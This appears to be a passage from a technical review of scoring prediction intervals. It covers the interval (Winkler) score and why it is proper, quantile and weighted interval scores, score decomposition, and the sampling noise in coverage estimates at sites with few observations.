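Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) compared 13 measures in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* and named the original CWC and the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) as the two most dependable. ENCE groups cases by their predicted standard deviation and compares predicted with actual errors in each group.

The main evidence for CWC came from a simulation. The researchers took the outcomes in 16 real data sets and created predictions by adding normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation to each outcome. They then damaged the predictions in four ways, such as reducing every stated standard deviation by 10%. They counted a measure as detecting the damage if its value worsened by at least 3%.

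They repeated the test 100 times for the most complex kind of damage, which distorted both the predictions and their standard deviations. CWC detected this damage in every run on 13 data sets and in 64% of runs on its worst data set. The interval score detected it in at least 98% of runs on six data sets but in at most 6% on seven others.

These results show that CWC responds strongly to some common faults. The researchers did not test intervals that lower the criterion without improving the forecast, so the results do not answer Pinson and Tastu's criticism.

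The 3% rule also favours measures that change steeply. If a forecaster makes correct 95% intervals 10% too narrow, true coverage falls to 92.2%. In a large test set, CWC with η = 50 rises to about 4.5 times the width of the correct intervals. The expected interval score also gets worse, as it should, but only by 2.2%, so under the 3% rule it would be counted as failing to detect the narrowing.

Some of the changes meant to damage the predictions may have improved them. When the researchers multiplied every prediction by 0.9, most proper scores improved on many data sets, and the researchers counted this as a failure of the scores. But the predictions were outcomes plus noise, and shrinking a noisy value can bring it closer to the outcome. If the outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the noise has standard deviation 1, multiplying by 0.9 reduces the mean squared error from 1 to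 0.90.

Wibbeke and colleagues called CWC the most reliable measure in their tests but recommended ENCE for general use. They reasoned that CWC depends on the choice of η, checks only one nominal level, and can miss poor coverage in some regions when coverage is good in others.

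## The interval score

Any criterion built only from overall coverage and average width treats an outcome just outside an interval the same as one far away. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, takes the distance into account. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) 1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u) 1{y > u}

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width. The other two are zero if the interval contains the outcome. Otherwise, one of them adds 2/α times the distance between the outcome and the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20. The interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 if the outcome is 15, and 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 if the outcome is 22. If the outcome is 20.1, it scores 12, so the penalty for a near miss is small.

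An interval from 8 to 24 scores 16 whether the outcome is 15 or 22. If those were the only two outcomes, the wider interval would have the better average score whenever more than 15% of outcomes were 22.

In 1995, Hamill and Wilks used a score equivalent to the interval score for 50% intervals and saw no obvious strategy for gaming it, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). The interval score is proper, so no strategy can beat honest reporting in expectation.

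### Why honest bounds get the best expected score

Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome Y has density f. The expected score is

(u − l) + (2/α) ∫_{y<l} (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫_{y>u} (y − u) f(y) dy

Raising u by a small amount adds that amount to the width in every case, and takes the same amount off the miss whenever the outcome lies above u. The derivative with respect to u is therefore

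1 − (2/α) P(Y > u)

The derivative of the expected score with respect to the upper bound u is 1 − (2/α) P(Y > u), which is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. The derivative with respect to the lower bound l is −1 + (2/α) P(Y < l), which is zero when P(Y < l) = α/2. The second derivatives, (2/α) f(u) and (2/α) f(l), cannot be negative, so this solution is a minimum. The bounds that minimize the expected score for a 90% interval are therefore the forecaster's own 5% and 95% quantiles.

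For example, if 8% of outcomes lie above u, raising u by a small step adds one step to the width and reduces the average penalty by 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 steps. If only 3% lie above u, the average penalty falls by 0.6 steps, and the forecaster would do better to lower u.

The penalty rate alone determines the best interval's coverage, which has no term of its own in the formula. Askanazi and colleagues note that if misses below the interval are penalized at rate λ_l per unit and misses above it at λ_u, the best interval leaves probability 1/λ_l below it and 1/λ_u above it. An evaluator who wanted 2% below and 8% above would set the rates at 50 and 12.5.

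With counts, several intervals can be equally good. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) give the example of an outcome that equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The 10% quantile can be 0 or 1 and the 90% quantile can be 2 or 3, so four central 80% intervals are correct.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
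| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Given enough data, a test for coverage of exactly 80% would reject three of these four intervals. The interval score ranks all four equally, so it remains usable for count data.

### A sum of two quantile losses

The interval score judges the two bounds separately. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, of a forecast x for the τ-quantile is

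QL_τ(x, y) = τ(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x

For the 95% quantile, an outcome above the forecast costs 0.95 per unit of distance and an outcome below it costs 0.05. The interval score is a scaled sum of two such losses:

IS = (2/α) [QL_{α/2}(l, y) + QL_{1−α/2}(u, y)]

For the interval from 10 to 20 and an outcome of 22, the lower bound's loss is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and the upper bound's is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Their sum is 2.5, and multiplying it by 20 gives 50, as before.

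An evaluator can average the two quantile losses separately to see whether one forecaster's advantage comes from the lower bound or the upper one. The score is also easy to train on, because quantile regression minimises it by minimising the quantile loss for each bound. Unlike PICP, the quantile loss changes whenever a bound moves, so ordinary gradient-based methods can minimise it.

### Intervals that won on width

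In Pinson and Tastu's wind-power counterexample, random intervals are narrower on average than the ideal interval at equal coverage. The ideal interval is 0.966 wide, and its rare, small misses add only 0.017, which gives an expected score of 0.98. The random forecast gives the full range, which scores 1, in nine cases out of ten and the single point 0.5 in the rest. Outcomes lie 0.375 from that point on average, so the point's average score is 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. The random forecast's expected score is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65.

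The interval score also corrects the ranking in the earlier example with an easy and a hard site. The honest intervals have the lowest total expected score, 16.5. The intervals with the smallest total width have a score of 17.2, because their narrow interval at the hard site misses too often and by too much. The constant-width intervals have a score of 21.1.

Gneiting and Raftery show the same reversal in a simulated time series whose variability depends on its latest value. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. One used the true quantiles given the latest value, another always used the long-run quantiles, and the third had the smallest average width that gives 95% coverage.

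| 95% intervals | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Long-run quantiles | 95.08% | 5.45 | 8.0 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.3 |

The intervals with the smallest average width shrink to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. They are 5% narrower than the true intervals but score 11% worse. The scores in the table are half those in Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 technical report, because their figure for the true quantiles, 9.55, is twice what their formula gives for normal intervals with this coverage and width. The halving does not affect the ranking.

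### Splitting the score into three parts

A single average does not reveal whether a forecaster lacks information or uses it badly. Allen and colleagues therefore split the expected interval score into the same three parts as Pohle, but call resolution "discrimination":

expected score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Two reference intervals define the parts of the expected score. The first is constant and runs between the long-run quantiles of the outcome. Its expected score is the uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is a recalibrated interval, which runs between the quantiles of the outcome among all cases where the forecaster issued the same bounds. Discrimination is the improvement in expected score from the constant interval to the recalibrated one. Miscalibration is the improvement from the forecaster's original interval to the recalibrated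 one.

Miscalibration is zero only if the interval forecast is auto-calibrated, the condition that Tsyplakov used for full distributions. For intervals, auto-calibration means that among all cases with the same forecast interval, a share α/2 of outcomes falls below the interval and the same share falls above it. Auto-calibration implies correct overall coverage, but the converse does not hold.

The noisily informed forecaster, who observes the state of the atmosphere μ with measurement error, illustrates the difference. For normal distributions, the parts of the score can be calculated exactly, and uncertainty is 5.83 throughout.

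| 90% intervals | Coverage | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows μ exactly | 90% | 1.71 | 0 | 4.13 |
| Noisy reading, treated as exact | 82% | 1.07 | 0.56 | 5.32 |
| Noisy reading, intervals simply widened | 90% | 1.07 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Noisy reading, forecast recalibrated | 90% | 1.07 | 0 | 4.76 |
| Ignores μ | 90% | 0 | 0 | 5.83 |

Widening the intervals brings coverage to exactly 90% but removes only about half of the miscalibration. The rest remains because the intervals still follow extreme readings too closely, and overall coverage does not measure this.

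### Estimating the parts from data

In real data, most intervals occur only once, so the evaluator has to estimate two quantiles from a single outcome. Allen and colleagues solve this by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. They call one interval higher than another if both of its bounds are at least as high. They then use isotonic distributional regression to fit a distribution to every case, as close to the outcomes as possible, while requiring that higher intervals get higher distributions. The 5% and 95% quantiles of each fitted distribution give the recalibrated interval.

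The regression cannot order nested intervals, such as 10 to 20 and 12 to 18, because neither is higher than the other. The regression uses only the order of the intervals, so it tests a condition somewhat weaker than auto-calibration. The two conditions are the same if the true conditional quantiles rise with the bounds.

Allen and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated cases. They used the ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters described earlier and added three others. The mean-biased forecaster shifts the true distribution up or down by 1 at random. The sign-biased forecaster centres the forecast on −μ instead of μ. The mixed forecaster chooses with equal probability between the climatological forecast and the sign-biased one.

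| Forecaster | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Climatological | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Unfocused | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Mean-biased | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Sign-biased | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |
| Mixed | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |

The ideal forecaster has the best interval score, although its coverage in this sample is further from 90% than the climatological or unfocused forecaster's. The mean-biased forecaster's intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's but score worse than the climatological forecaster's.

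Estimated discrimination is zero for both the climatological and the sign-biased forecaster, for different reasons. The climatological forecaster has no information about μ. The sign-biased forecaster knows μ exactly, and a user could recover it by reversing the sign, but the method detects information only when higher intervals go with higher outcomes. Allen and colleagues consider such a reversed forecast unlikely in practice.

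They also scored eight methods on real data, including a task to predict how many comments each of 8,190 Facebook posts would receive. A neural network trained on quantile loss had 89% coverage, a mean width of 1.57 and a score of 4.34. A version with a conformal correction had 90% coverage and a mean width of 1.11, but a worse score of 6.17. Dividing the average penalties by the miss rates shows that the corrected network's misses were about twice as large on average. Coverage and mean width both favour the corrected network because neither measures how far the misses fall outside the intervals.

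The decomposition typically needs an effective sample of at least 500 cases. Correlated cases and nested intervals both reduce the effective sample. One method in the study produced so many nested intervals that the regression could order only 51% to 61% of pairs. Even the ideal forecaster's miscalibration estimate is slightly above zero in a finite sample, because the regression fits some of the noise. An evaluator with a few dozen observations per site can compute an interval score for each site but would have to combine sites to estimate the score's components.

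### Averaging across sites

The interval score has the same units as the outcome, so sites with large values dominate a plain average across sites. Suppose forecasters A and B both issue intervals for the flow of a river and a small stream. The baseline is a constant interval from each site's historical record.

| | River | Stream | Plain average | Average ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
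| Baseline | 500 | 10 | 255 | 1.00 |
| Forecaster A | 400 | 4 | 202 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster B | 380 | 8 | 194 | 0.78 |

B has the better plain average because its score on the river is 5% better, but A has the better average ratio because its score on the stream is half of B's. A water authority whose costs rise with the volume of water might reasonably prefer the plain average, while someone who cares equally about every site would prefer the average ratio.

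Averaging score ratios across sites can mislead when one forecaster is the baseline for another. If forecaster A's score is half of B's at one site and double at another, A's average ratio to B is 1.25, and so is B's to A, so each looks 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions, and its ranking does not depend on the baseline.

A ratio to a baseline is in effect a skill score, usually written as 1 − (forecaster's score)/(baseline's score). Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The baseline's score depends on the same outcomes as the forecaster's, so an extreme outcome raises it and makes the forecaster's miss count for less. This favours intervals that are slightly too narrow. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible for a related skill score for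 yes-or-no events as the number of independent forecasts grows. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing each site's divisor in advance from historical data, since dividing a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper.

Another approach is to take logarithms of the bounds and the outcome before scoring. The interval from 10 to 20 with an outcome of 22 then scores ln 2 + 20 ln 1.1 = 2.60. An interval from 1,000 to 2,000 with an outcome of 2,200 gets the same score, although in the original units the scores would be 50 and 5,000. The score is still proper for central intervals, because the logarithm of a 5% quantile is the 5% quantile of the logarithm. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' numerical forecasts, uses this version so that questions with large answers do not dominate.

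*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* recommends taking the logarithm of infection counts before scoring forecasts, because epidemics grow exponentially and errors on the log scale correspond to errors in the growth rate. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the paper first adds 1 to every count. This gives relative errors less weight when counts are very small.

A perfect forecaster has the best expected score with or without the log transformation, but the transformation can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters. It gives more weight to relative errors in quiet periods and less to large absolute errors at the peak. The evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

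As with scaled widths, a low scaled score may only mean that a site is easy to forecast.

### When forecasts are missing at some sites

Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only if the forecasters predicted exactly the same cases. By this standard, if A forecasts at both an easy site and a hard one, and B forecasts only at the easy site, their overall scores are not directly comparable.

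| | Easy site | Hard site | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Forecaster A | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Forecaster B | 5 | none | 5 |

B has the lower average only because it skipped the hard site. At the site they share, A scores better. As with coverage, the simplest remedy is to compare only shared cases, but this does not show how B would have done at the hard site.

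When there are many forecasters, few cases may have a forecast from everyone. The evaluator can then compare forecasters in pairs, taking the ratio of their average scores over every case that both forecast. The geometric mean of a forecaster's ratios to all the others determines its overall rank. This method uses more of the data, but different pairs are compared on different cases.

If the forecasters were supposed to cover every site, filling the gaps with the baseline is more appropriate. B's average then becomes (5 + 15)/2 = 10, which is worse than A's 8. This rule gives a missing forecast the same score as the historical record, so a forecaster who could beat the record gains nothing by skipping difficult sites. In every case the evaluator should report how many forecasts were missing and where.

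### Several levels at once

A forecaster may issue a median and intervals at several levels. The weighted interval score combines them. For a median m and K central intervals, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives the formula

WIS = (1/(K + ½)) × [½ |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) IS_k]

Here IS_k is the interval score at nominal coverage 1 − α_k. Suppose the median is 15, the 50% interval runs from 13 to 17, the 90% interval runs from 10 to 20, and the outcome is 22. The 50% interval scores 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 and the 90% interval scores 50. The weighted score is

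(1/2.5) × (0.5 × 7 + 0.25 × 24 + 0.05 × 50) = 4.8

The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in each interval score, so the weighted interval score equals twice the average quantile loss over all the quantiles, here 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In a 2020 preprint, Bracher and colleagues divide by K + 1 and give the median double weight, so their values differ slightly from those of the formula above.

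As the forecaster adds more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the whole predictive distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function F with a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It is the area under the squared difference between the two curves. The CRPS equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value, and so does the weighted interval score when the forecaster issues only a median.

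*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) proposed the weighted interval score for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects a median and 11 intervals from each team. The score splits into the width of the intervals, a penalty for forecasts that were too high, and a penalty for forecasts that were too low.

Two models of influenza activity in the United States in the 2016/17 season illustrate the weighted interval score. One week ahead, the first model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and the second's covered 100%. The second model had the better (lower) average score, at 0.25 percentage points compared with 0.35 for the first. Their intervals were similarly wide on average, but the first model incurred larger penalties for misses. Ranking the models by closeness to nominal coverage would have reversed their order.

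### Sensitivity to distant misses

One distant outcome can dominate the average interval score. Suppose 100 intervals at the 90% level, where the penalty rate is 20, are all 10 wide. Ninety contain the outcome, nine miss by 1 and one misses by 100. The average score is 10 + 1.8 + 20 = 31.8, and the miss by 100 accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. The problem is worse at the 99% level, where the penalty rate is 200.

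Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a daily count, such as hospital beds needed. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a 95% quantile of 118, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a 95% quantile of 128. The outcome is 190, far above both. F gets the better logarithmic score, which uses only the probability given to the actual outcome, because F has a slightly heavier tail. G gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 to F's 105.3 according to the 2022 *Correction*, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared according to G would have been short of fewer beds. But a scientist asking which model better explains the data may prefer a score that ignores distance.

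Capping the penalty makes the score improper. If misses larger than c are penalized as if they were c, raising the upper bound u reduces the penalty only when the outcome Y lies between u and u + c. The best upper bound then satisfies P(u < Y < u + c) = α/2, which leaves a probability of more than α/2 above u, so the interval is too narrow.

Transforming the outcome does not have this drawback. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, subject to technical conditions, the score remains proper for central intervals if the evaluator first applies any increasing function to both the bounds and the outcome. A function that flattens out at large values limits the influence of distant misses. The ordinary interval score is the only one in this family that both treats the two sides alike and stays the same when the evaluator adds a constant to the bounds and the outcome. These properties make it a natural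 default, though other scores in the family are also valid.

### Cooke's objection to scoring cases one by one

Cooke (2022) argues in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that scores for individual outcomes are generally unsuitable for evaluating or combining experts. Suppose an expert gives heads a probability of ½ on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the standard proper scores, the expert gets the same score on each toss whether it lands heads or tails, so 100 heads would give the same total as 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities. Cooke favours scores that compare the expert's stated probabilities with frequencies over the whole set.

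The objection is right that an average score alone cannot show whether an expert is calibrated. The same is true for intervals, because ten misses in one fortnight give the same average as ten equal misses spread over a year. But the score is still useful for comparing experts. After 100 heads, a rival who had given heads a probability of 0.9 would have a much better total. To judge a single expert's calibration, the evaluator also needs a coverage check or a test for clustered misses.

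Cooke also compares intervals for an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1. The central 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. The interval from 0.1 to 1 has the same width and coverage, but its expected score is 1 because the expert and the evaluator have different targets. If an interval is meant to leave 10% below and nothing above, the penalty for misses below should be 10 per unit instead of 20, which lowers the expected score to 0.95.

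In another of Cooke's examples, an expert who may choose the nominal level lowers the expected score from 0.95 to 0.51 by issuing a central 2% interval instead of a 90% one. Scores at different levels are not comparable, so the evaluator must fix the level in advance. Cooke acknowledges that fixing it at 90% blocks a similar trick, issuing the single point 0.5, because the point then has an expected score of 5.

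### Central or shortest intervals

Askanazi and colleagues object that the interval score can penalise a forecaster who aimed for the shortest interval. Their example is a skewed distribution between 0 and 1, with its highest density at 0 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10). The shortest 75% interval has width 0.13 and correct coverage, and its expected score is 0.29. They compare it with a central interval whose bounds are both slightly too high. That interval has width 0.19 and only 70% coverage, but its expected score is 0.26, which is better because lower scores are better.

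This result occurs because the interval score rewards good estimates of the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. The shortest interval starts at 0, so its lower bound is not meant to estimate the 12.5% quantile. If a forecaster does not state which kind of interval the bounds represent, the interval score may evaluate them against the wrong target.

A different score would not solve the problem in general, because the shortest interval is not elicitable. Brehmer and Gneiting extend Frongillo and Kash's proof of this to broader classes of distributions. An example that they take from Frongillo and Kash shows why no score can work, here with 90% intervals:

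- Under distribution F₀, 90% of the probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 10% from 2 to 5. The shortest interval is 0 to 1.
- Under F₁, 90% is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and 10% from 2 to 5. The shortest interval is 0 to 2.
- Under any mixture of F₀ and F₁, even with only 1% of F₁, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 90%. The shortest interval is again 0 to 2.

Suppose a suitable score existed. Under F₀, it would give the interval from 0 to 1 a strictly better expected score than the interval from 0 to 2. The difference between these expected scores changes in proportion to the share of F₁ in the mixture, so the interval from 0 to 1 would still have the better expected score when that share is small enough. But the interval from 0 to 2 would have to have the better expected score for every positive share, which is a contradiction.

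The proof does not cover every class of distributions. For example, Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of normal distributions. For practical use, they recommend central intervals and the interval score. Central intervals also remain central after a transformation such as taking logarithms, whereas the shortest interval generally does not remain the shortest.

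Because of this difficulty, Askanazi and colleagues suggest replacing interval forecasts with full predictive distributions, which contain more information and can be evaluated with proper scores. If users want only two bounds, however, asking explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles removes the ambiguity.

### Extra penalties for low coverage

Some users want a score that penalizes intervals with too little coverage more heavily. Raising the penalty rate changes which interval scores best. With a rate of 30 instead of 20, the best interval leaves a probability of 1/30 on each side, so forecasters would have an incentive to label 93.3% intervals as 90% intervals.

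Schweizer and colleagues instead raise the penalty only when PICP falls below their minimum acceptable coverage, C_a, which allows for chance variation. Their modified mean Winkler score multiplies every miss penalty by

exp(2 × (C_a − PICP)/(1 − PICP))

if PICP is below C_a, and by 1 otherwise. With 1,000 test cases, C_a is 88.4% for 90% intervals. If PICP is 80%, the multiplier is 2.3, so each unit of distance costs about 47 instead of 20.

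In a very large test set of independent cases, the modified score keeps the main advantage of the original. Correct intervals have a PICP close to 90% and a multiplier close to 1, so their score is almost unchanged. Any other forecast has an ordinary interval score that is no better in expectation, and a multiplier of at least 1 cannot improve it.

In a small test set, the modified score is not strictly proper. With 100 independent cases, correct 90% intervals have about a 7% chance of a PICP below C_a, and a forecaster can reduce that risk by widening them. If the errors are normal, intervals 2% to 3% wider than the correct ones have the best expected modified score, but they improve it by only about 0.1%. The incentive to widen intervals is therefore far weaker than under CWC with a test set of the same size.

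## Comparing coverage between sites with few and many observations

Many sites have only a few dozen observations, so their PICPs can differ widely by chance even if the forecasts are equally good everywhere. The calculations below assume that hits and misses are independent. Correlated observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

### How much PICP varies by chance

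Count each hit as 1 and each miss as 0. If true coverage is p, one observation has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the total number of hits in n independent observations has variance np(1 − p). PICP is that total divided by n, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.9, the standard error of PICP is 0.3/√n. Increasing n a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 observations, therefore reduces it only tenfold, from 9.5 to 0.95 percentage points.

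With ten observations, PICP can only be a multiple of 10%, so 95% is impossible. If the intervals' true coverage is 90%, the probability that PICP equals 100% is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability is 39% for a PICP of exactly 90%, 19% for 80%, and 7% for 70% or less.

The table compares the four weather stations described earlier. The z-value is the deviation from 90% coverage divided by the standard error. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) apply the same statistic to hospital death rates. The last column gives the probability of a deviation at least this large in the same direction if the intervals were correct.

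| Station | n | PICP | Deviation (points) | z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 87% | −3 | −3.2 | 0.001 |
| B | 200 | 95% | +5 | +2.4 | 0.008 |
| C | 20 | 100% | +10 | +1.5 | 0.12 |
| D | 10 | 80% | −10 | −1.1 | 0.26 |

The evidence of a fault is strongest at site A, even though its deviation is the smallest. Sites C and D have the largest deviations, but correct forecasts would often produce results like theirs.

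The 20-point gap between C and D is weak evidence that the two stations differ. Together they have 30 observations and two misses. If true coverage were the same at both, the chance that both misses would fall among D's ten observations would be (10 × 9)/(30 × 29), or about 10%. The 8-point gap between A and B is stronger evidence of a difference because it is more than four times its standard error.

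### A confidence interval for each site

The evaluator can show this uncertainty by reporting a confidence interval for the site's true coverage with each PICP. The textbook formula, PICP ± 1.96 √(PICP(1 − PICP)/n), works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For station C, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 hits can't prove that the prediction intervals never miss. For station D, the interval extends to 105%.

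Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the textbook 95% interval can fall short of 95% coverage even in larger samples, and that it does so unpredictably. With 100 observations, it contains the true proportion 95.2% of the time if that proportion is 0.106, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 0.107. The same two figures apply to prediction intervals whose true coverage is 89.4% and 89.3%, because the result is the same whether one counts hits or misses. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

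The Wilson interval contains every value of p that the data do not contradict, meaning every p for which PICP lies within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from p itself and not from PICP. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for a site with X hits gives

(X + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(PICP(1 − PICP) + z²/(4n))

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For station D, the centre is 9.92/13.84, or 71.7%, and the half-width is 22.7 points.

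| Station | PICP | 95% Wilson interval for true coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 85% to 89% |
| B | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| C | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| D | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The intervals for A and B exclude 90%, and those for C and D include it. The intervals also show how large a shortfall might be, separately from how strong the evidence for it is. Coverage at A is almost certainly too low, but probably by no more than 5 points, while coverage at D could be correct or 40 points too low.

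*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for coverages near 100%, where the usual approximation fails. The interval contains the true coverage at least 95% of the time, whatever that coverage is. For station D it runs from 44% to 97%. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is essential.

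No choice of confidence interval makes up for having too few observations. Under the Wilson criterion, at least 35 observations are needed to conclude that a site's 90% prediction intervals are too wide, even if every observation falls inside its interval.

### Rankings of sites

Suppose 500 sites have 20 observations each, and true coverage is exactly 90% at all of them. The chance that all 20 observations at a site fall inside their intervals is 12.2%, so about 61 sites will show 100% coverage. The chance that 15 or fewer do is 4.3%, so about 22 sites will show 75% or less, and the worst will probably be near 65%. An evaluator who mapped the 22 lowest sites might notice that several are on the coast and look for a reason, even though the differences in coverage are due to chance. In the next test, the 22 lowest sites and the 61 highest would both average about 90%.

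When sites have different numbers of observations, those with the fewest take up nearly all of the top and bottom of the coverage ranking. Suppose 250 of the correctly forecast sites have 20 observations each and 250 have 1,000. Of the sites with 20 observations, about 98 will have coverage of 95% or more and about 81 will have coverage of 85% or less. Almost all the sites with 1,000 observations will have coverage between 87% and 93%.

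### Summary measures that depend on the number of observations

Evaluators often summarise a network's calibration by the mean absolute deviation of the site PICPs from the nominal level, or by the share of sites within 5 percentage points of it. Both measures depend on the number of observations per site, n, even when every forecast is correct.

| Observations per site | Mean absolute deviation from 90% (points) | Share of sites from 85% to 95% |
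|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 39% |
| 20 | 5.1 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 94% |
| 200 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | over 99.9% |

The deviations do not cancel, because taking absolute values makes them all positive. For large n, their mean is about 0.24/√n.

A forecaster whose intervals cover too few observations can look better than a correct one if it has more observations per site. Suppose the target is 90%. If true coverage is 87% at every site and each site has 1,000 observations, the mean absolute deviation from the target is 3.0 points, and about 97% of sites are within 5 points of it. With correct intervals but only 20 observations per site, the mean absolute deviation is 5.1 points, and 75% of sites are within 5 points.

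*pintervals* (2026), which presents a software package, compares several methods by the mean absolute error of their coverage across four regions of the United States. Comparing methods on the same test cases is safer than comparing networks, because chance affects every method to a similar degree. But chance still makes the differences between methods look smaller. With 20 observations per site, true coverage of 87% everywhere gives a mean absolute deviation of 6.1 points, only 1 point more than with correct coverage.

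Squared deviations are simple to correct for sampling variance. The expected value of (PICP − 0.9)² is (p − 0.9)² + p(1 − p)/n, where p is the site's true coverage and n is its number of observations. Subtracting PICP(1 − PICP)/(n − 1) at each site removes the second term on average. This lowers the root-mean-square deviation for the four stations from 7.6 points to 3.6. The corrected value for a single site with few observations is unreliable and can be negative, so the method needs many sites.

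The lowest coverage among several groups is also biased downward, because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance made too low. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, assigned each image a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. When they calibrated each of four groups separately, coverage averaged 90.2% across the groups and the lowest was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the average, about the same gap that an exactly valid procedure would show.

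The correction can change conclusions. In *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, Boruah (2026) divided test cases into four groups by predicted value and measured how far the worst group's coverage fell below the method's overall coverage. Boruah then used the actual group sizes to simulate the shortfall that would arise if true coverage were the same in every group, and subtracted it from the measured shortfall.

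On the smallest of five data sets, with 88 test cases, chance alone accounted for 6 to 10 points of the reported shortfalls, or between a third and two-thirds. On the two largest, with more than 4,000 test cases each, it accounted for about 1 point. Correcting for chance overturned two conclusions from an earlier study of the smallest data set. Conformalized quantile regression, classed as a failure in that study, failed on only one of the five data sets, while a method classed as a success failed on three. Standard split conformal prediction still failed on four.

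The evaluator can use the same simulation to compare sites. For each site, they draw a random number of hits from a binomial distribution with the site's own n and the nominal coverage. They then compute the summary measure and repeat the process several thousand times. An observed value within the simulated range is little evidence that coverage at the sites differs from nominal.

### What a test of PICP can detect

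Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, uses PICP as a formal test. Prediction intervals pass if their nominal coverage lies within the 95% confidence interval around PICP. Pernot calculates that confidence interval with a version of Wilson's formula that accounts for PICP taking only discrete values.

Chemists often have only a few hundred reference values, so Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, calculated how many a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given error in coverage. For 95% intervals, a test needs at least 150 values to detect an actual coverage of 99%, about 200 to detect 90%, and more than 2,000 to detect a difference of 1 point. For 50% intervals, it needs about 800 to detect a 5-point shortfall.

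A similar calculation for 90% intervals, using the normal approximation, gives these sample sizes:

| True coverage of 90% intervals | Observations needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 85 |
| 85% | about 320 |
| 87% | about 840 |
| 89% | about 7,200 |

Passing the test is weak evidence that a small site's intervals are correct. Pernot warns that splitting the data into groups can therefore give a false impression of good calibration. Suppose true coverage is 86% at 20 sites with 50 observations each. Coverage at a typical site is only 0.9 standard errors below the nominal 90%, so most sites pass. Pooled coverage is typically 4.2 standard errors below 90%, which is decisive evidence of undercoverage. Pernot would trust the overall rejection here, because the separate tests have too little power to count as evidence against it.

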